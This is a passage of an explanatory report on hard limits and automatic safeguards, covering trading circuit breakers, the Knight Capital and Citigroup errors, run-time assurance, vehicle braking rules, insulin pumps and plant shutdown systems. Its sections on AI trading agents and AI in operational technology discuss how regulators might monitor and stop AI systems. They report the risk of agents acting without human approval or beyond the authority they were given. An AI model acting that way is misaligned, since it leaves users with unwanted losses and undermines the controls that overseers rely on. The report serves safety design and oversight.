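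If the fund's share is in the S&P 500 and its reference price is $50, the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $47.50, the share enters a "limit state". Unless buyers accept or sellers withdraw all the offers at that price within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five.

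The band moves with the price. If the five-minute average falls to $49, the lower limit becomes $46.55. A share can therefore lose 20 percent over a day without reaching the lower limit, if it falls slowly enough. The bands limit sudden moves, which are more likely than gradual ones to come from a mistake, and give traders time to react.

Market-wide trading halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. The table gives the thresholds from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), with index levels for an assumed close of 7,000.

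| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading halts for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 6,090 | Trading halts for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day |

The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The SEC, the American markets regulator, made the scheme permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). It was still in force in April 2026, when NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminded firms of an upcoming test.

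The 7 percent threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges' review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), found that the system promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time. But at CME, which runs the main market in S&P 500 futures, staff learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading manually. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded.

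### Knight Capital

A falling index triggers a market-wide halt, so the halt offers little protection against a single broker whose software is buying some shares and selling others. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way in about 45 minutes.

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to abandoned code called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted traded shares, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and didn't retest the code. In July 2012, a technician installing new software on the eight servers that routed orders missed one. The new software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg.

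Power Peg was still on the eighth server, and on August 1 it processed 212 small customer orders carrying that signal. It kept sending child orders after another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete. The 212 orders generated millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

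A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault almost immediately, but Knight had no such check. Its price limit didn't apply to these orders because they arrived before the market opened. Regulators had approved the single-share price bands two months earlier, but the bands weren't yet in operation.

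Knight's staff had some warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in the 33 Account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account also collected positions from other sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

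If the loss grew steadily, it came to $460 million divided by 45, or about $10.2 million a minute. On that assumption, an automatic stop would have saved the following amounts:

| Automatic stop after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |

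Knight probably lost money more slowly at first, because the failed repair later increased the number of orders and Knight's own trading increasingly moved prices against it. If so, an early stop would have saved even more than the table shows.

Knight already had a suitable limit, a maximum position of $2 million for its 33 Account, but hadn't linked it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so at a steady rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. If losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000 by then. In practice, stopping the orders might have taken a few seconds and cost Knight about $1 million.

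Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its desks accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the controls on that system without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup

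On May 2, 2022, several limits at Citigroup's London trading business blocked most of a mistaken order. A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

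The trader did check the value, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus 1 for each unit. The trader therefore saw −58,000,000, which seemed right.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the bank's financial soundness, counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader could override them all at once without reading them, and did. This is what happened to the basket:

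| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks cancelled any order for a single stock worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders fell below the limit. Before the remaining orders went through, a final confirmation box showed their correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

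Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first orders, and the bank lost $48 million. Selling immediately would have done much more damage, but the trader had selected an algorithm that spread the sales over the day.

The bank's human monitors did almost nothing to stop the order. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Instead, they phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market had dropped. A second team had most of its alerts filtered out by software, and it emailed the first team about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake on a separate risk screen at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, and needed another three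 and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the order.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole London order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

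Even the new limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion could get past it. A hard block has to allow the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, so it is a poor defence against moderate mistakes. London's soft block on baskets was set much closer to ordinary business, at $100 million. It went off, but the missing data prevented it from displaying the basket's value, and it was one line among 711. A soft block that made the trader retype the amount might well have exposed the error.

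### Trading by AI agents

An AI agent might place thousands of orders without even the two clicks required of the trader at Citigroup, and regulators have begun to consider how to control that. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave on June 30 as Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". This leaves room for human approval of selected actions. She added that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though she expected that this could change quickly.

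Breeden's main worry about trading was that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way. Limits inside each firm can't prevent this. Suppose 200 firms each cap their agent's sales at $25 million, and news leads every agent to sell $20 million. Together they sell $4 billion without any firm breaking its limit. The combined sales would trigger a market-wide halt only if the S&P 500 fell 7 percent.

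She therefore suggested, as a topic for research, new guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on simulations to explore which features of agents lead to herding. A switch that stopped only AI trading would also need a reliable way to identify AI trading, whereas the existing halts depend only on an index.

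European supervisors have concentrated on the limits inside firms. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. In it, ESMA explains that existing rules require hard blocks on price, order value, volume, message rate and repeated execution, and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders may not get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces.

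Several of ESMA's expectations address the faults at Knight and Citigroup. ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the running total of the child orders never exceeds the parent order. Repeated soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading. ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity, even when a person authorises the orders. Firms that trade this way therefore need the automatic limits as well as any human approval.

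ESMA says less about AI specifically. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major, untested change in a model's behaviour, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component. It also expects a firm that uses someone else's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. This ability will matter more as firms build trading agents on models that AI companies run.

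Writing for FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, Ruppert reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents are moving from discussion into early use at member firms. He lists trade execution agents, which analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. The risks he names include agents acting without human approval or exceeding the authority their users meant to give them. He does not say how many firms use such agents, and his observations create no new rules.

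The market access rule already applies to these agents. A broker's software can reject an order above the capital threshold without any information about whether a person or a language model sent it, or why. This makes hard constraints especially useful for limiting systems that are hard to understand.

### Spending limits for agents

A broker's credit or capital threshold works as a spending limit for a customer whose agent trades shares. Shopping agents need a similar limit from a bank or card company. Breeden said that people had so far mostly used AI agents to recommend purchases and had completed the payments themselves, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment too.

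A spending limit lets customers consent in advance instead of approving every purchase. They decide how much the agent may spend, and perhaps where. The limit should cover the total as well as each payment, for the same reason that a broker has to add up child orders. Suppose an agent may spend up to $100 at a time, and a fault makes it order the same $80 basket of groceries every minute. It would spend $4,800 in an hour without exceeding its limit. With an added cap of $300 a week, the fourth order would fail and the customer would lose at most $240 that week.

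The bank or card company should keep the tally, because an agent that keeps its own may get it wrong, much as Knight's router kept sending orders that another system had recorded as complete. If a customer has several agents, or one agent with several cards, the separate limits may also add up to more than the customer intended.

A spending limit doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible. An agent with $2,000 to spend on a holiday can book the wrong week for $1,900. Restricting it to certain merchants would reduce the risk of fraud but wouldn't prevent that mistake, so a customer might still want to approve large or non-refundable purchases. There would be few enough of these to review individually, unlike routine purchases such as groceries.

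Spending limits also don't determine who pays for a mistake within the limit. Breeden said regulators and industry still have to settle who is liable for erroneous or fraudulent payments and how users authorise a series of transactions. Without clear liability rules, a bank might set a customer's limit too high because it expects someone else to bear the loss.

### What the limits cost

Every limit stops some legitimate business, which creates pressure to loosen it. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when prices were swinging widely, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent. This was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years, and on the day of the mistaken basket the system suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5 percent threshold four days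 later. An increase that expired automatically would have avoided the problem.

Trading halts may also cause the panic they are meant to contain. If investors expect trading to stop at a 7 percent fall, those who badly need to sell may rush to sell at 6 percent, which pushes the market towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a model that compares a market with a circuit breaker to one without. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the chance of a halt rises at an increasing rate.

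China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Under its new rules, a 5 percent move halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent move closed the market for the rest of the day. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The gaps between the American thresholds are six and seven points, which gives investors less reason to rush to sell after the first halt.

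Evidence from the four American halts in 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate near the threshold, but acknowledged that it is hard to know what would have happened without one. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found in detailed trading data that investors instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening, but also more trading, especially purchases of the worst-hit stocks.

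These halts are a weak test of the magnet effect. Three of them came within six minutes of the market's opening, and on March 16 the index crossed the threshold one second after the open, so investors had hardly any time to see the limit approaching during normal trading. The market drifted down to the limit only on March 18, over about two hours. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, though its members were exchanges and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms. The S&P 500 still closed down more than 7 percent on three of the four days. A halt mainly gives investors time to find out whether there is a good reason to sell, and it can't remove that reason if there is one.

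Stopping payments can do more harm than stopping trades. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, so halting a market is usually a safe fallback. If a bank's kill switch blocks all payments because one agent is malfunctioning, employees may go without wages and a house sale may collapse. Another bank that was counting on an incoming payment may be unable to make its own, which could spread the disruption to people who never used an agent.

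A payments kill switch should be as narrow as possible. A bank could block new payments from the faulty agent while allowing wages, rent and payments that customers make themselves, but only if it already labels agents' payments separately. It would also need another way to make urgent payments that the agent normally handles. Breeden raised a similar need when discussing cyberattacks, asking whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. A Ukrainian programme launched in 2022 was designed to allow this.

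## Hard constraints in vehicles, medical devices and industrial plant

A stock market can pause for 15 minutes and rarely injure anyone, but an aircraft in a dive can't pause. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times to order the student to recover. During the third call, a system called Auto GCAS, which F-16s had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

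The instructor understood the danger and had decided what to do, but could only shout at a pilot who couldn't hear. Auto GCAS could act without any response from the pilot.

### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance. A primary controller, which can be a person, a neural network or any other system, proposes an action, and a monitor predicts where that action would lead. If the result looks safe, the action goes ahead unchanged. If it doesn't, a simpler backup takes over. The version that switches between two complete controllers is called the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule, which looks one time step ahead:

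- if the proposed action keeps the next state inside the safe set, carry out the proposed action
- otherwise, carry out the backup action

Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, but the primary controller can be as complicated as they like. Auto GCAS, for example, works without a model of why pilots lose consciousness. A developer can likewise retrain a neural network without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method supplements confidence in the primary controller but doesn't replace it. If the backup had to take over from a car's software every few minutes, the car would perform poorly even if every intervention worked.

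The monitor has to check whether the system is in the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep it within its limits from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, so it is still within its limits and therefore in the allowed set. It isn't in the safe set, because no brakes could stop it in time. When engineers can't map the safe set in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup instead, for example by calculating whether braking hard would still stop the car in time after the proposed action.

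### The barrier condition

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, and another kind of monitor changes the proposed action only as much as it has to. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The monitor then permits only actions for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* · *h*, with *a* a positive number

The safety margin *h* may shrink no faster than *a* · *h*, so the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. Under this rule, the margin never falls below its starting value multiplied by *e*^(−*at*), so it can approach zero without crossing it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes safety as never leaving a set, which here is the set of states where *h* is at least zero. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives a more general condition, replacing *a* · *h* with any strictly increasing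 function of *h* that is zero at zero.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. The margin *h* is 10 minus the level, and the engineers set *a* at 0.1 per minute. The rule then limits how fast the level may rise.

| Level | Margin *h* | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | 0.5 m a minute |
| 7 m | 3 m | 0.3 m a minute |
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.1 m a minute |
| 10 m | 0 m | None |

If an AI controller fills the tank at 0.3 metres a minute, the monitor does not intervene until the level reaches 7 metres, then gradually closes the valve. The level takes 34 minutes to rise from 7 to 9.9 metres, instead of just under 10 minutes. A larger *a* would shorten this delay but would need a valve that closes faster.

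For a car approaching a wall, the margin has to include speed. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second each second, a car travelling at speed *v* needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, so *h* is the distance to the wall minus *v*²/16. With *a* at 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour) faces these limits:

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | What the monitor requires |
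|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 80 m | Nothing, for any ordinary car |
| 65 m | 40 m | No acceleration |
| 45 m | 20 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 8 m/s² |

The guarantee holds only if the brakes slow the car as quickly as the formula assumes. Here it assumes a dry road. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, a car that starts braking 25 metres from the wall hits it at about 14 metres per second. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the tank's gauge can be off by 20 centimetres, the engineers should treat 9.8 metres as the limit. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) studies how to adapt barrier conditions to systems whose state is known only approximately. *Information Control Barrier Functions* applies the condition to sensing, restricting a vehicle's movements so that it can keep estimating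 its position.

### Following distance

The best-known rule of this kind for cars is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It requires a car to stay far enough back that it can avoid the car in front whatever that car does. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes out the minimum distance:

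*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*A*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *A*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at its maximum, *A*, for the whole reaction time, then brakes at only *b*, the least braking its designers promise. The front car brakes at its maximum, *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

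Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour), the reaction time is half a second, *A* is 3 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The answer then depends mostly on how hard the rear car is guaranteed to brake.

| Promised braking, *b* | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 s |
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |

The rule gives an exact distance, but someone must choose its parameters, and the choice changes the distance by a factor of four. If the car is set to brake at up to 8 m/s², the gap can be short, but the car must then brake that hard when the car in front does, even with a vehicle behind it. A gap of 83 metres allows gentler braking but makes other drivers more likely to cut in, and the car must drop back each time they do.

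When the gap is too small, the car has to make a "proper response", which here means braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the rule with mathematical proofs, including a version for two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both share responsibility for stopping. RSS aims to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident, but a car that obeys the rule can still be hit from behind.

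### Automatic emergency braking

RSS acts early to preserve a gap, whereas automatic emergency braking acts when a crash is about to happen. At 20 metres per second, a car needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.25 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. Few supervising drivers could respond that quickly. But a driver who is about to steer around a parked van may also be 1.25 seconds away from it, so a system that brakes much earlier will often brake unnecessarily.

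Carmakers have managed this trade-off fairly well. PARTS, a partnership between American regulators and carmakers, reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2022 that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. These studies compared cars on real roads, so the drivers of cars with and without the systems may also have differed. The result for unlit roads still makes sense, because a braking system can't respond to a pedestrian its sensors haven't detected.

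Automatic emergency braking sometimes activates needlessly. In 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation covering nearly 3 million Hondas after owners complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. On a busy motorway, this can cause a rear-end collision, which the system is meant to prevent.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it.

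The simplest hard constraint is a maximum dose. An insulin pump limited to 10 units at a time will block an entry of 50 units when someone meant 5, but it will deliver a mistaken 8. Citigroup's limit on single-stock orders had the same weakness. Several doses can also be too much together even if each is within the limit, because insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours and can't be removed. Systems therefore track the insulin already delivered.

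Low-glucose suspension stops an insulin pump when glucose falls to a threshold, often 70 milligrams per decilitre. It is most useful at night, when the person who would otherwise respond to an alarm is asleep. In the ASPIRE In-Home trial, which Bergenstal and colleagues published in 2013, 247 patients prone to low glucose at night used a sensor and pump for three months, about half of them with automatic suspension. The group with suspension had 37.5 percent less exposure to low glucose at night, measured by depth and duration. Four severe episodes occurred without suspension and none with it, though these are too few to be strong evidence. Average glucose control was no worse with suspension.

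A wearer who is awake can restart the pump, so the suspension blocks insulin without asking anyone but leaves the wearer on the loop.

Waiting until glucose reaches the threshold is also rather late, because the insulin already under the skin will keep pushing it down. If glucose is at 100 and falling by 2 a minute, it will reach 70 in 15 minutes. Newer systems therefore predict glucose and stop or reduce insulin delivery in advance. In a six-month trial of 168 people published in 2019, Brown and colleagues tested one that also raises the dose when glucose is high. The share of time that users spent in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while it stayed at 59 percent in the comparison group. The trial tested the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the safety limits contributed.

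Stopping insulin is safe only for a while. The pumps in the ASPIRE trial resumed delivery within two hours, because a longer interruption increases the risk of ketoacidosis. A false low reading can therefore harm people by making a pump withhold insulin they need. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give false low readings for long periods. It had received reports of seven deaths and 736 serious injuries that might be connected. Those figures include people who made their own dosing decisions from the readings, so they don't measure the risk from automated pumps.

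### Shutdown systems in plants and reactors

For decades, chemical plants have used one system to control the process and a separate protection system to shut it down if a measurement crosses a limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip brings the plant to a safe state after a reading goes out of bounds, and shouldn't normally reset itself. An interlock blocks dangerous commands from either an operator or the control system, such as opening two valves that must never be open together.

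A protection system may sit idle for years, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. Suppose a process gets out of control once in ten years and the shutdown system fails 0.005 of the time. The rate of hazardous events is

0.1 a year × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

or one in 2,000 years. This is an average rate and doesn't mean that the plant has 2,000 quiet years ahead. Over a 30-year life, the chance of such an event is about 1.5 percent, and a company with 100 such plants should expect one every 20 years.

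The figure of 0.005 also depends on testing. If a valve has seized, nobody finds out until the next test or the next emergency. The probability of failure on demand is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. For a device that fails once in 100 years on average and is tested every year, that is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. If the company tests every five years instead, the probability rises to 0.025, and the hazardous event becomes five times as likely, at once in 400 years. The test has to cover everything from the sensor to the valve, and HSE warns that the valve or other final device is often the least reliable part.

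The protection system also has to be independent of whatever it protects against. CANDU reactors have two separate fast shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, so a fault that jams the rods shouldn't affect the liquid. Engineers also prefer devices that need no power to act. For example, an electromagnet can hold a rod up, and power can hold a valve open against a spring, so a power cut drops the rod or closes the valve.

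The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had two layers of protection against overfilling one of its tanks, and both failed on December 11, 2005. Petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people. The float in the tank's gauge kept sticking, and staff had resorted to timing the filling with alarm clocks, according to JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The alarms relied on the gauge, so they were useless once it stuck. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but its test lever was in the wrong position, and nobody had fitted the padlock that would have held it in the working position. JRC found that the company that installed and maintained the switch hadn't understood its modes.

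### What an operator's response is worth

Process engineers also estimate the probability that a person will fail to respond correctly to an alarm. HSE puts this at typically 0.1 in a well-designed system, and no lower than 0.01 where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The table applies these figures to the plant that has one demand in ten years.

| Protection | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between hazardous events |
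|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 years |
| Operator, typical | 0.1 | 100 years |
| Operator, best case | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.005 | 2,000 years |
| High-grade automatic shutdown | 0.0005 | 20,000 years |

Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can normally claim that an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. If it claims more, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses all have to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, which also covers automatic shutdowns. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some practitioners claim no risk reduction from the operator's response, while others claim a factor above 10.

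Ordinary control software gets no more credit for reducing risk than a person does. According to 2016 slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, a plant's normal control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. Automation can be given a higher figure only when engineers design and test it for safety and keep it separate from the normal control system.

It can be worth having both an operator and an automatic shutdown. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005, which gives one hazardous event in 20,000 years. But if both rely on the same gauge, the operator gets no alarm when the gauge fails. If gauge failures account for 0.003 of the shutdown system's 0.005 probability of failure, the probability that both fail rises to about 0.0032, or one event in 3,100 years, and most of the benefit of adding the operator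 is lost.

The typical factor of 10 means that operators respond correctly nine times out of ten, far better than most of the reviewers in the experiments on automation bias, but the tasks are very different. Industry guidance requires a safety alarm to have top priority, stay in view while it is active and come with a simple written response that never varies. The operator doesn't have to judge whether a fluent answer is wrong. The same factor shouldn't be assumed for someone who reviews an AI's recommendations all day, or for an operator in the middle of an alarm flood.

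### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, power stations and traffic signals. On December 3, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for these systems, partly because it can produce plausible but false information.

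The agencies accept more limited uses. Predictive models already help detect equipment faults, while language models are mostly used on the business side, perhaps with data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

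That warning is also a reason not to rely on the operator when an AI changes settings every second. The agencies' other recommendations are better suited to this case. They advise operators to set limits for safe behaviour and to fall back on conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance drops below a threshold. Manual control requires staff who still have the skills for it, and the guidance lists the loss of those skills among the risks of AI. It also recommends comparing false alarms with the base rate of real faults, which would help plants avoid the problems hospitals had with sepsis alerts.

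All of this is voluntary, and much of it isn't new. HSE's older guidance already treats a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

Nothing appears to have directly replaced the guidance in 2026, but two related documents followed. On May 1, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents in ordinary IT environments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, which would rule out using an agent to run a refinery.

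The other document, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), announced in April that the US standards agency NIST would develop advice for infrastructure operators. Its examples of trustworthy features include robots with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which are conventional backups that always respond in the same way to the same input. Another example is AI systems that lose performance gradually and alert human supervisors when conditions deteriorate. This is close to run-time assurance, although the concept note sets no requirements.

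### Boeing's MCAS

An automatic safety function can cause a disaster if it acts on bad data. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. When a sensor showed a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

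On October 29, 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the plane was flying normally. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

MCAS had some features of a hard constraint. It acted without the pilots' approval, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. But the pilots could cut power to the motor that moved the tail, so formally they were on the loop. The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight did this and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel for moving the tail by hand far enough.

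Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken activation within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing relied on pilots to catch a fault in the automation without giving them enough information or a realistic amount of time.

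A well-designed run-time assurance system would have avoided at least two of MCAS's faults. MCAS couldn't distinguish a high nose from a broken sensor, because it used only one sensor. It could also push the nose down again after each correction by the pilot, so its total authority was much greater than that of a single push. Boeing's redesign in effect put a hard constraint on this safety function. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

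### False readings and needless trips

When two sensors disagree, a system can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. MCAS can acceptably switch off in that case, because pilots can fly the plane without it. A reactor's shutdown system can't, so plants often install three sensors and act when any two agree.

Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real problem and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, missed problems fall to 0.01 percent but false trips almost double, to 2 percent. With two-out-of-three voting, both rates are about 0.03 percent.

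The calculation assumes that sensors fail separately. Three sensors from the same batch may freeze at the same time, and the majority will then be wrong. Voting doesn't catch every pattern of bad data either. In 2008, a Qantas A330 dived after false spikes from one of its three sensor units got past its computers' checks.

A sensor can also work perfectly and measure the wrong thing. HSE's example is a stirrer that keeps a chemical reaction cool by mixing the contents. A sensor on the shaft will report normal speed even if the blades have fallen off, so it is better to measure how hard the motor has to work. Similarly, a plant should measure the flow of cooling water and not just whether the pump is running.

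Needless trips create safety risks as well as lost production. Restarting a large plant is risky, and staff who have seen several false trips may start bypassing the system. Plants need some way to override a trip for maintenance, but uncontrolled overrides gradually turn a hard constraint into a soft block. HSE expects plants to control who may authorise an override, and to record and review each one.

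### When stopping is dangerous

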